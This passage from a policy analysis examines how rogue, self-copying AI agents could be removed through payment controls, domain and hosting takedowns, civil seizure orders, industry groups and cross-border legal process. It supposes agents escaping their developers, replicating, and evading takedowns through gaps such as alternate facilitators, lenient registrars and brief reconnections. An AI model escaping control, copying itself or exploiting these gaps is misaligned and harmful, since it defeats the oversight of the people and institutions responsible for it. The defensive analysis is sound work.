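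x402, a protocol that the exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, does not require an identifiable person. It takes its name from a long-unused web status code, 402, meaning "payment required". When an agent requests a service, the server replies with a price, a currency, a blockchain network and an address to pay. The agent sends back a signed payment, and a company called a facilitator usually checks it and submits it to the blockchain for the seller.

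A hosting company could use x402 to rent a server to an agent that has no account or name and hasn't passed a sign-up check. The company can still require an identity before it sells. The facilitator can refuse a payment from a suspicious wallet, but a company that disagrees can switch facilitators or process the payment itself. If the payment is in USDC, Circle can freeze the wallet. The facilitator's standard check won't reveal that an agent is rogue, because it only compares the payment with the company's terms and doesn't show whether a person approved it.

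You et al. also found that a signed payment can allow more than the payer intended. In their example, a person lets an agent spend up to $25 on coffee by Friday. The wallet signs a permit with the right shop, amount and date. But the date limits only when the shop can submit the permit. Once the shop submits it, whoever controls the shop's key can take the $25 at any time and send it anywhere.

They generated 2,130 signed objects of this kind and ran nearly 63,000 programs to see what each one made possible. Of these objects, 1,680 allowed a transfer the buyer had not approved. A check of the visible details and expiry date, combined with a list of approved addresses, still let 265 through. Their own checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. This is a strong result, but on a test they designed themselves, though they also tried independent ways of breaking it.

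Closure would be useful when an agent is spending someone else's money. Some wallets let their owner delegate spending to an agent with no end date, so the agent could keep spending long after the owner forgot about it. If every permission expired after a month, an abandoned agent would lose this source of money unless the owner renewed the permission. Closure would not restrain an agent that holds its own key, because that agent needs no permission.

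Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider giving agents their own currency, with some human oversight whenever somebody exchanges it for ordinary money. That exchange would be a new chokepoint, but a rogue agent would have little reason to accept the currency while its customers and suppliers still used stablecoins or bitcoin.

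## Domain and hosting removal, and how soon services return

An agent with savings can run for months after its income stops, but a copy on a rented server stops as soon as the hosting company switches the server off. Hosting companies and registrars have long removed phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords, and researchers have measured how long removal takes. Researchers have also tracked illegal online services after police seized their domain names. Many of these services were back online within two days, but without most of their visitors.

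### From complaint to cut-off

Anyone who wants a malicious website removed can complain to several companies. Public records show which registrar sold the domain name and who holds the IP address it points to.

| Company | What it can switch off | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | A domain name it sold | The server, which still answers at its numerical address |
| Registry | Any name under its ending, whoever sold it | The server, as above |
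| Content delivery network | Its own relay between visitors and the server | The server, which may move to another relay |
| Host | The server, or the customer's whole account | The name, which its owner can point to a new server |
| Upstream network | The host's connection to the rest of the internet | The machines, which keep running but can't reach anyone unless the host has another connection |

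A content delivery network passes pages on to visitors from its own machines, so outsiders see its address instead of the server's. A complaint about that address goes first to the network, which has to forward it to the host. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) found in *7 Days Later* that 99.8 per cent of the addresses behind phishing sites belonged to delivery networks, web firewalls or cloud services. Blocking such an address would also block many innocent sites, but the companies running these services know where the real server is and can tell the police.

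A registrar can only suspend a whole domain name. If criminals hide one phishing page on a car dealer's website, suspending the domain also cuts off the dealer's email. The host can delete the page and leave the rest of the site alone. Similarly, if a rogue agent is running on a hijacked company server, the host or the owner should clean the machine.

A rogue agent that only contacts other services does not need a domain. Other agents might use one to sell through their own website, send email from their own address, or give their copies a meeting point that stays the same when they change servers.

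A public website doesn't always need its own domain. In Lee and colleagues' data on the ten most imitated brands, about 45 per cent of phishing sites used a web-hosting service such as Wix. Only the hosting service can remove one of these sites without harming its other customers.

### What registrars must do

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) sets rules for generic domain endings such as .com and .org through its contracts with registries and registrars. Country endings such as .de follow national rules. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required a registrar to act "promptly" when it has actionable evidence that someone is using a name for phishing, malware, a botnet or pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site). The requirement covers spam only if the spam delivers one of these.

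The registry must at least pass the evidence to the registrar, and it may suspend the domain name directly. ICANN's *Advisory* on the new duties suggests that registries are best placed to handle threats that span many registrars, such as botnet software that keeps generating new domain names.

ICANN set no deadline for registrars to act on a complaint. In one of its examples, a registrar takes up to two business days to suspend a five-day-old domain that imitates a bank. In another, a registrar takes up to three business days to ask the owner of a hacked site to clean it. If a complaint arrives on a Friday, two business days can last until Tuesday. By then, a copy of an agent with an average lifetime limit of four days would have reached that limit.

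An agent that broke into other people's machines and installed itself there would fall under the definition of malware. Domain Name Wire points out that the duties don't extend to website content unrelated to the listed abuses, so they would not cover an agent that rented its servers and sold ordinary services. A registrar could still drop such a customer under its own terms, but ICANN could not force it to.

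In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations, and its enforcement got more than 2,700 domain names suspended. By comparison, blocklists added about 4,000 newly registered generic domain names a day during one week in September 2025, according to OSIR's *ICANN* (2026), a registrar's summary of an ICANN study. Nearly all removals therefore depend on registrars acting without pressure from ICANN.

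ICANN can withdraw the accreditation of a registrar that refuses to act, but the process can take months. It ended its agreement with Trustname, a "bulletproof" registrar, on 27 August 2026 after trying for months to make it act on phishing reports, according to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). An agent that registered domains with such a registrar early in that process could keep them until it ended.

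A proposed rule would help against an agent that uses many domains. It would require registrars that receive a complaint about one domain to investigate the customer's other domains too, which they have no duty to do at present (webhosting.today, 2026). The GNSO, ICANN's policy body for generic domain endings, published the proposal in its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* in August 2026. The working group plans to publish its final report in September 2027, so the duty is still some way off.

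ICANN researchers tested how much such checks might find. They took domain names from blocklists and looked for others that had the same registrar and technical set-up and were registered, or first used, within seconds or hours of the original. They found at least one related name for 56.4 per cent of the malicious names. OSIR, which sells to customers who automate their registrations, objects that these signals look much like ordinary automation. The objection is self-interested, but automation is as weak a signal here as when a customer rents servers.

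Limits on automated registration might prevent some of these names from being registered. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared registrars and domain endings to see what attracted phishers. Registrars that let programs register names or open accounts had 401 per cent more malicious domains, after allowing for price and other features. Restrictions on who may register were associated with 63 per cent fewer. These are correlations, and Nosyk and colleagues expect some criminals would use stolen identities if every registrar adopted such restrictions. But automated registration would be at least as convenient for a rogue agent as it is for phishers.

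### How long removal takes

Lee and colleagues checked 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes over five months, starting when each appeared in an industry feed. Nosyk and colleagues timed how long registrars and registries took to suspend phishing domains after the domains appeared on a blocklist. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) covers the earlier stage, from a phishing domain's registration to its detection.

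The older malware figures come from URLhaus, a project that collects the addresses of malware downloads, and from the security company Recorded Future, which tracked control servers, which send orders to infected computers.

| What they timed | Typical time | The slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites, from detection to removal (Lee and colleagues) | Median 5.5 hours | Mean 54 hours; longest 38 days |
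| Phishing domains, from blocklisting to suspension (Nosyk and colleagues) | Mean about one hour | Longest nearly 18 hours, leaving out names that nobody suspended within a month |
| Phishing domains, from registration to detection (*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*) | Median 16.3 days | Mean 206 days |
| Malware downloads, from report to removal (URLhaus, 2019) | Mean over 8 days | – |
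| Control servers, total time in use (Recorded Future, 2020) | Mean about 55 days | – |

Whether removal keeps up with copying depends more on the mean lifetime of a copy than on the median, because a copy that survives for a month can reproduce for a month. Suppose that hosts removed nine in ten copies after five hours but took 38 days to remove the tenth. The average lifetime would be almost exactly four days, and the slow tenth would account for about 95 per cent of it. If the agent copies itself every four days, that is the longest average lifetime an enforcer can allow without the number of copies growing.

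If hosts removed every copy as quickly as they remove phishing sites, in a mean of 54 hours, each copy would leave only 0.56 successors and the agent would die out. But Lee and colleagues measured the 54 hours from detection, and a copy that went unnoticed for 16 days would already have left four successors. Phishing sites may be easier to detect than the 16.3 days between registration and detection suggest, because criminals can register a name and leave it unused for a while, during which there is nothing to detect.

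More complaints would not necessarily speed up removal. Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 domains to 22 registrars, and those domains lasted 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains they did not report. They suggest that many registrars already subscribe to the blocklists, or that others were complaining at the same time. The security company Netcraft reports a median phishing takedown time of 33 minutes and credits direct channels to hosts and registrars, though it sells this service and so has an incentive to present it well.

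Phishing is also unusually easy to prove, because a screenshot of a fake bank login page is enough to convince almost any abuse desk. A malware control server may show visitors nothing, and a server running a rogue agent would look much the same from outside. The longer times for malware are therefore probably a better guide to how fast hosts would act against an agent, even though they are several years old.

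Some laws set deadlines for removing or blocking content. Since June 2022, hosts serving the European Union have had one hour to remove terrorist content after an authority orders them to. Except in emergencies, a host receiving its first order gets at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure. A US law gives online platforms 48 hours from the victim's request to remove intimate images published without consent. Italy's system for blocking pirated sports broadcasts allows 30 minutes.

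None of these laws covers a server just because a rogue agent is running on it. A similar law for agents would help most with hosts that take days to act, since many registrars suspend phishing names within about an hour without such a law. It would not shorten the time investigators need to identify a copy of the agent and obtain an order. If that took five days, cutting the host's response from a day to an hour would reduce the copy's lifetime from six days to just over five.

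### The seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

Removing a website achieves less if its operator puts it back up the next day. The best evidence on how soon sites return comes from police action against "booters", websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games.

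US, British and Dutch police seized booters' domains in two waves. On 14 December 2022 they took 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and they arrested seven people around that time. On 5 May 2023 they took another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. Britain's National Crime Agency also ran fake booter sites that warned anyone who registered.

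In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results. The researchers had helped police choose the targets and hosted the warning page to which police redirected visitors. The page worked as a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives traffic meant for a seized domain, and logged 20.7 million requests in under eight months. The researchers used traffic estimates from the web-analytics company Similarweb for sites still under their operators' control. They also followed the booters' Telegram channels and read 1,704 posts on a hacking forum.

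After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May returned, in a median of 42 hours. Most kept almost the same domain name but with a new ending. Operators also became more practised, and when police seized nine booters a second time, their operators took a median of only one hour to get a working site onto a newly registered name.

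The replacement domains set up after the December seizures attracted 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the seized ones had, and those set up after the May seizures attracted hardly any.

Vu and colleagues then tested whether attacks had fallen. They used data from two networks of decoy machines that attackers mistake for useful relays, customer alerts from the security company Netscout, and the running totals that booters publish to advertise themselves. They fitted a statistical model to two years of weekly counts, allowing for the long-term trend and the time of year. The last column below is calculated from the model's coefficients.

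| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before the December seizures | Afterwards | Fall, after adjusting for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks typical of booters (UDP) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Netscout, other attacks (TCP) | 300,000 | 240,000 | 1%, not statistically significant |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

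Vu and colleagues put the worldwide drop in attacks after the December seizures at 20 to 40 per cent, lasting about six weeks at most. They found no significant effect from the May seizures. The December figures may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable wave of seizures.

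The recovery came mostly from small new booters. The two largest, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters advertised, survived both waves of seizures. So the seizures hurt the businesses that lost their domains, but customers bought attacks from other sellers.

Police have continued to seize booter domains. In April 2026 they seized 53 in an operation involving 21 countries, arrested four people and obtained databases with more than three million user accounts (Paganini, 2026, *Operation PowerOFF*). They also began warning users they had identified. The US part of the operation covered eight domains and included searches of the booters' servers, with help from organizations including Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and PayPal (U.S. Justice Department, *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*).

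On 15 September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a DDoS platform that advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that it had more than 550,000 users. The department had already seized one of its domains in 2022, but the service kept going for nearly four more years.

### Which agents would lose their customers

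The booters that returned did badly because their customers didn't follow them. About three-quarters of the network addresses that reached the warning page had visited only one seized site, which suggests many customers knew of no other. A major directory of booters closed after the December seizures, and booters largely disappeared from search results. Customers who didn't read an operator's Telegram channel were unlikely to learn the site's new name, and the fake police sites gave them a reason to distrust it.

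A rogue agent that sold to the public through its own website would be in a similar position. The agent in the earlier example earned $200 a day and spent $150. If it lost 80 per cent of its customers, its income would fall to $40 a day, and it could not pay for its server even if it restored the website within a day. It would have needed to earn $750 a day beforehand to survive that loss. A domain seizure could therefore shut down a copy without anyone finding its host, if the agent had little savings.

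When a service moves to a new domain, customers that are programs might be no more likely than people to follow it. Some booters sold attacks to other booters through automated requests, and this traffic fell from about 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300 within a week of the December seizures. Some programs kept sending requests to the seized domains for months. But an agent with a few business customers could send each of them its new address, and would lose far less business.

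Many agents would not depend on visitors to a website. An agent might rely on stolen cryptocurrency or hijacked machines, or find clients on a freelance marketplace. Seizing a domain would barely reduce such an agent's income, so the 80 to 90 per cent loss of visitors is no guide to the effect on that agent. The marketplace could still close its account, and the host could still switch off its server.

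If an agent's copies use a domain name to find each other, seizing the domain would cut them off from one another. Enforcers could also redirect the domain to a sinkhole, a server they control, which would record the address of each copy that tried to connect. They could then send the list of addresses to the hosts. The list might be more useful than the disruption, because finding the copies is the slow part of removing them.

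### Disconnecting a whole host

When a host ignores complaints, the networks that connect it to the internet can disconnect it. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the control servers of several of the largest spam botnets in 2008. Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, sent evidence from security researchers to McColo's two main upstream networks, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both cut the company off on 11 November, without a court order.

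Worldwide spam fell by half to three-quarters within about a day, depending on who measured it. The infected computers were still running, but they had lost contact with the servers that controlled what they sent.

Four days after it was disconnected, McColo briefly reconnected through a backup arrangement with another network, TeliaSonera. The operators of the Rustock botnet used those hours to move control to servers in Russia before TeliaSonera ended the connection. The Srizbi botnet returned later that month through backup domain names. By the second half of March 2009, Google's mail-filtering service was measuring as much spam as before the disconnection.

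Disconnecting McColo reduced spam for about four months, while the effect of the booter seizures lasted six weeks at most, although spam and DDoS attacks are different businesses. McColo was an unusually good target because so many botnets had their control servers there. If rogue agents were spread across hundreds of ordinary hosts, there would be no single host to target, and no upstream network could disconnect a large cloud company without cutting off hospitals, banks and much of the web.

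Disconnecting a small host that shelters many copies of an agent could work better than disconnecting McColo did against spam. The spam botnets ran on infected machines around the world, which survived McColo's disconnection. The agent's copies would be on the disconnected machines, so they could no longer earn money, pay for new servers or install themselves elsewhere.

That holds only while the host stays offline. In Palisade's tests, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy itself to another machine, so a reconnection as short as McColo's could give it time to escape. To prevent this, upstream networks would have to warn the host's other possible suppliers before disconnecting it, and police would have to reach the machines before anyone restored its connection.

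## Civil seizure orders and industry working groups

Some hosts and registrars ignore complaints, and others want legal cover before they cut off a customer. A court order deals with both problems, and a company can obtain one without the police. Microsoft first used one against a botnet in 2010, when it sued the unknown operators of the spam botnet Waledac. The tactic had reportedly never been tried against a global malware attack, according to ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*. *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court* (Prince, 2010) reports that a federal judge in Virginia ordered 277 domains cut off on 22 February. Microsoft has since used the method dozens of times, and Google has copied it.

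### How the lawsuit works

The plaintiff has to show that the botnet injured it, so Microsoft pleads several claims that cover different harms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorised computer access sue. The Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, covers fake login pages that carry Microsoft's logo and malware that poses as its software. Trespass to chattels is a common-law claim for interfering with someone's movable property, in this case computers.

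All three appear in a typical order of this kind, the *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Microsoft's complaint against Thallium, a North Korean espionage group, added a claim of cybersquatting, which means registering a domain name that imitates a trademark.

Microsoft files the complaint under seal, hiding it from the public, and asks for an ex parte order, which a judge can grant without first hearing the other side. It does this because operators who heard about the case in advance could move to new domains within minutes. US court rules allow such an order only if waiting for a hearing would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, though the judge can extend it.

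Microsoft then serves the order on the registries, registrars and hosts. Nobody accuses these companies of wrongdoing, but the All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts give third parties the orders needed to make a ruling effective. A registry typically has to transfer the domains to Microsoft or disable them, and it also has to block further changes and preserve the records.

Microsoft can point the transferred domains at a sinkhole, so that infected computers get no more instructions. Internet providers can use the addresses the sinkhole logs to warn the computers' owners.

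The complaint calls the defendants "John Does" because Microsoft doesn't know who they are. The court lets Microsoft notify them by email and on a public website. They rarely reply, and when they don't, the judge can make the order permanent by default. *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, the case against the Necurs botnet, ended this way.

The best record of the early steps is the docket in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a page about two malware programs that shared servers.

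| Step | Time taken | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation before the lawsuit | Months | Waledac, 2010 |
| Sealed complaint to restraining order | 1 day | Amadey-StealC, 10–11 June 2026 |
| Restraining order to public notice | 13 days | Amadey-StealC |
| Restraining order to preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends | 26 days | Amadey-StealC |
| Time the defendants have to answer | 21 days from notice | Amadey-StealC |
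| Preliminary to permanent injunction | Nearly 18 months | Necurs, March 2020 to September 2021 |

The judge took only a day. The procedure is slow mostly because it takes time to investigate and to prepare everyone to act at once.

Waiting quietly for thirteen days does little harm when a botnet's domains stay the same, but it would make an order much less effective against an agent that copies itself. Suppose Microsoft listed the servers of 100 copies in its complaint and hosts cut them off two weeks later. If each copy makes a new one every four days and lasts eight days on average, about 575 copies would be running by then, and only about 17 of them would be on the list. An order against something the copies share, such as a domain or a wallet, would lose much less of its effect during the delay.

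Courts can update an order when defendants move to new domains. In 2024 three defendants in Vietnam who sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts broke an injunction by reopening their marketplace at a new domain. Microsoft's law firm, Cahill, obtained a supplementary injunction, and Microsoft seized that domain too (Cahill, 2024). A judge can also appoint a court monitor to oversee the seizure of new domains without a new lawsuit each time. In a case against a Chinese espionage group, a monitor served from the end of 2021 until June 2025, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*.

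Microsoft also reports that its action against the account sellers reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent. A cut that large would make the agent in the earlier eight-day example die out. But the sellers were one large business with a website to seize, whereas an agent could open its accounts directly.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), infected millions of Windows machines starting in late 2008. Every day, each infected machine used the date to calculate a list of domain names, then tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could take control by registering just one of these names. Researchers who had worked out the formula could calculate the names in advance, but they had to secure every one to keep the author from taking control.

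Early versions of the Conficker worm produced 500 domain names a day under eight endings, including .com, .org and .cn. Researchers began by buying the names, but continuing would have cost thousands of dollars a day for as long as the worm survived, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009). In January 2009 security companies and domain firms began organising what became the Conficker Working Group, through which registries could reserve or block the names directly.

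On 4 March researchers found a new version of Conficker. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). SecurityWeek reports that 103 of these top-level domains belonged to countries or territories. Most of their registries had no formal relationship with ICANN, and some were subject to local laws that made blocking difficult.

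ICANN's staff contacted the registries one by one. They had less than three weeks to organise this, according to the Conficker Working Group's report on lessons learned (2010). According to InternetNews.com's *Conficker*, one registry operator, Afilias, had blocked more than 300,000 names before the worm began using the new list, and expected the total to pass a million within the year.

The group considers its biggest success to be that the botnet's author never gained control of it, and nearly everyone interviewed for its report agreed. In the slide deck *Conficker Sinkhole*, however, Zeigast, an engineer who helped run the sinkhole, counts anything less than complete blocking as failure.

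That seems too strict. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names on a given day, so one missed name would have reached about 1 per cent of them. The author would have needed a working name every day for a month to reach about a quarter.

The more serious gap was a peer-to-peer channel that let infected machines pass updates directly to each other. No registry could block it. In April 2009 the malware's author used the channel to install Waledac's spam software on some of the machines, ten months before Microsoft went to court over the Waledac botnet.

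Blocking the domain names also did not remove the worm from infected computers. The working group judged the effort to clean them a failure, and nearly a million were still infected six years after it began, long after the attackers had lost interest. Defenders have repeated the blocking more easily. In 2020, Microsoft predicted more than six million domain names that the Necurs botnet would use in the future and worked with partners in 35 countries to block them.

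Blocking a list of domains would do much less to a rogue agent than to a botnet. An infected computer mostly sits idle without instructions, but an agent with its own copy of a model can go on earning money and copying itself. It also has no fixed formula for choosing where to meet its other copies, unless someone gave it one. The organisation of the Conficker response is the part worth repeating. Within weeks, competing companies and about a hundred registries agreed to act against one program on the word of a few researchers, mostly without court orders.

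### Lumma Stealer and its successors

Lumma Stealer was malware that criminals rented by subscription to steal passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency wallets. Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025. The FBI identified at least 1.7 million data thefts, according to Justice Department affidavits.

Microsoft sued on 13 May in a federal court in Georgia. Faegre Drinker's *The Lumma Seizure* explains that the defendants included Lumma's operators and people who marketed and used it, and that the restraining order required third parties to hand over domains. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* says that, with the court's order, the company seized about 2,300 domains or had other companies suspend or block them. More than 1,300 of them went to Microsoft's sinkholes.

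The Justice Department used criminal seizure warrants against Lumma's sales operation. On 19 May it seized two domains where customers logged in to manage the data they had stolen. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those the day after. Europol and Japan's cybercrime centre acted against the infrastructure within their reach.

Lumma recovered anyway. The security company Trend Micro found that the number of accounts Lumma targeted fell in May and was back near its usual level by July. Microsoft has since added Lumma to a standing programme that keeps removing its new infrastructure.

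Lumma declined more sharply that autumn, after someone published the alleged personal details of its core members. Trend Micro reported that customers moved to competitors, including StealC. As with the DDoS-for-hire sites, losing customers' trust did more damage than losing the domains.

StealC and Amadey were among the targets of a major civil action that Microsoft brought in 2026. Different criminals had written the two programs, so Microsoft would previously have sued them separately. This time, its investigators used AI tools to find the infrastructure the programs shared, which took minutes instead of hours or days. Its lawyers then treated both groups as one conspiracy under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law written to fight organised crime.

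Tageblatt's *Schlag gegen Hacker* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Germany's federal police disabled 200 servers on 24 June and cut the criminals' access to 18,000 victims' computers. These numbers measure the size of the operation but don't show how much of the criminals' business has come back.

A smaller action in January 2026 is more relevant to rogue agents because its target, RedVDS, rented cheap, disposable Windows servers to fraudsters. An agent renting from such a seller would lose the machine it ran on if the servers were seized. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* explains that Microsoft obtained orders in both Florida and Britain because a British company hosted the machines, and that the British case was Microsoft's first civil action outside the United States. By March RedVDS had lost more than 95 per cent of its infrastructure, according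 to Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA*, though the figure probably comes from Microsoft.

### Who is the defendant?

"John Doe" stands for a human being whose name the plaintiff doesn't know, and the procedure depends on that person having done something. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York had authority over 25 unidentified people because they had distributed malware in New York and infected devices there. A program is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and if nobody controls an agent, it is unclear whose conduct could give a court this authority.

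In two of the three cases described at the start, there is still a person to sue as John Doe, either whoever launched the agent and walked away or whoever stole a model and set it running. That person may have lost all control over the agent, but a court can hold them responsible for what they did even if, like botnet operators, they don't appear in court.

A defendant is hardest to find when an agent escapes from its developer without human help, because there is no unidentified person to sue as John Doe. The US government now calls such events "control incidents", which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines as incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any attacker directed.

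The plaintiff could sue the developer, which is at least a known company within a court's reach. Ordering the developer to stop the agent would be useless if the developer had already lost control of it, but the lawsuit would give the judge a case in which to order hosts and registries to cut off the copies. Whether a judge would extend the All Writs Act that far is untested. A sensible developer would support the plaintiff's request for such an order.

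The claims would fare differently:

| Claim | Position if a person launched the agent or stole the model | Position if the agent escaped without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Strong if the person meant the agent to break into computers, weaker if they didn't | Doubtful, because the law requires intent or knowledge and no person had it |
| Trademark | Good if the agent imitates a brand, since infringement doesn't require intent | The developer might be liable, but the link is weak |
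| Trespass to chattels | Good for hijacked machines | Doubtful for the same reason as computer fraud |
| Breach of contract | Good for a cloud or model company whose terms the account holder broke | Possible against the developer only if it held the account |
| RICO | Needs a criminal enterprise, which one absent person is unlikely to be | Very unlikely |

Cloud companies and model developers would make the best plaintiffs, because agents are likely to misuse accounts on their services. Microsoft has already brought such suits against people. In May 2026 it sued people who had opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts to get certificates that made malware look legitimate. The claims included breach of contract, trespass, RICO, computer fraud and trademark (internetcases, 2026). In a separate case, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* concerns people who used stolen keys to enter and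 misuse its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft began that case without knowing the defendants' names, and the amended complaint names four of them.

Industry bodies can also take part. Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about cyberattacks, worked with Microsoft to obtain an order against three phishing services in October 2026, according to *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). The government can also be the plaintiff. In *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017), the Justice Department asked for an ex parte order against the Kelihos botnet under fraud and wiretapping laws.

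If an agent rents its own servers, pays its bills and sells harmless blog posts, the host could still close its account under the host's terms. A court order would be needed only if the host refused, but nobody would have grounds to seek one because the agent has injured nobody.

US law already lets a trademark owner who can't find a cybersquatter sue the domain name itself, and the court can cancel or transfer the name. Congress could extend this to servers and wallets used by an agent that no responsible person controls. The change would be modest in form, but it would need a definition of "no responsible person" that didn't include customers who were merely slow to answer an email. In 2014, a court order obtained by Microsoft against one domain service took about four million hostnames offline (Krebs on Security, 2014).

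Even a weak case could be worth filing for the information it might produce. The day after Microsoft filed the Amadey-StealC complaint, the judge also granted expedited discovery, which lets a plaintiff demand records from other companies early in the case. Records from hosts and payment companies could lead investigators to other copies of an agent, or show that a person was controlling it after all.

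### A standing group for rogue agents

The Conficker group had to find its members while the worm was spreading. A standing group of cloud companies, model developers, payment firms and registries would already have names, phone numbers and an agreed standard of evidence. Its main job would be to pass on the leads that one company finds and another can use:

| Member | What it could share | Who could use it |
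|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Network addresses from which an agent sends requests, and stolen keys it has used | Hosts, to find its servers |
| Cloud company | Addresses of other copies, and wallets found on a disconnected server | Other hosts and payment firms |
| Payment firm | Hosts that one wallet or card has paid | Those hosts, to check the accounts |
| Registry or registrar | Other domains the same customer bought, and addresses logged by a sinkhole | Hosts and internet providers |

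This kind of sharing works against human criminals. Microsoft and Google took down a marketplace for virtual machines in September 2026. In *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines*, Cawley (2026) attributes the takedown to sharing signals. Sharing leads might also have shortened the nine days it took to trace the July break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI.

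Several groups have appeared since July 2026, but none has the job of cutting off rogue AI agents. On 15 July the White House said it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities that AI had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Sharing these helps to fix flaws an agent might exploit, but it doesn't help a host that is already running a rogue agent.

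The closest candidate is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed on 27 July, published a draft for it on 4 August. Contributors included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, keep detailed records and notify the organisations affected.

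The Linux Foundation's draft *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE's purpose as learning rather than "blame or enforcement" and compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. This is a sensible way to get companies to admit mistakes, since few would report an incident to a body that might cut off their service.

In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that near misses would be the most valuable reports. An agent's misbehaviour often has no software flaw to patch and no fixed signature to search for. But a running copy has an address, an account and usually a means of payment, which are the details a host needs. SAFE's invitation covers cloud providers and AI developers but doesn't mention payment firms or registries.

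The proposed deadlines are also too long for removal. Cybersecurity Dive gives the example of 72 hours to notify customers, in which time the number of copies in the earlier examples would more than double without removals. A removal group would need to pass on addresses within minutes or hours and leave the analysis for later. One body could handle urgent alerts while SAFE reviews incidents.

The guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that developers set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, which could help a hosting company that found a suspicious agent know whom to contact. But the guidance is voluntary and addresses organisations that train, test or deploy agents, not the hosts, banks and registries that might discover one. Such a channel is also of little use if the agent runs on an open-weight model that the developer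 released a year ago.

US companies may soon have less legal protection when they share such information. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a federal task force discussed in November how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, but that the law on sharing cyber threat information expires in December 2026. That law shields companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they exchange technical signs of an attack. If Congress lets it lapse, company lawyers will probably want to review each exchange first, and the delay could give an agent time to copy itself.

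## Cross-border legal process and safe havens

A hosting company can switch off a server after an email from another country, without waiting for a treaty procedure. Police need a foreign government's help when the host refuses, or when they want the customer's records or the machine. They usually ask for it through mutual legal assistance, in which one state's authorities use their legal powers to help another state's investigation.

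### A request for legal assistance, stage by stage

Suppose German police trace a copy of a rogue agent to a server in the United States, and the host won't act without a court order. A German prosecutor writes a request that states the facts, the suspected crime and what Germany wants, such as the customer's records or a copy of the disk. Germany's central authority for these requests checks the request, adds a translation and sends both to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs.

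That office checks whether the request meets the treaty's terms. The conduct must typically be a crime in both countries, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. If the request doesn't include enough facts for an American court, the office writes back with questions. Otherwise a federal prosecutor applies to a judge for an order, the host or the FBI carries it out, and the office sends the results to Germany.

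In 2013 a review panel appointed by President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests for mutual legal assistance. A Council of Europe assessment from the same period noted that practitioners found the procedure "too complex, lengthy and resource intensive". It found response times of 6 to 24 months, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*.

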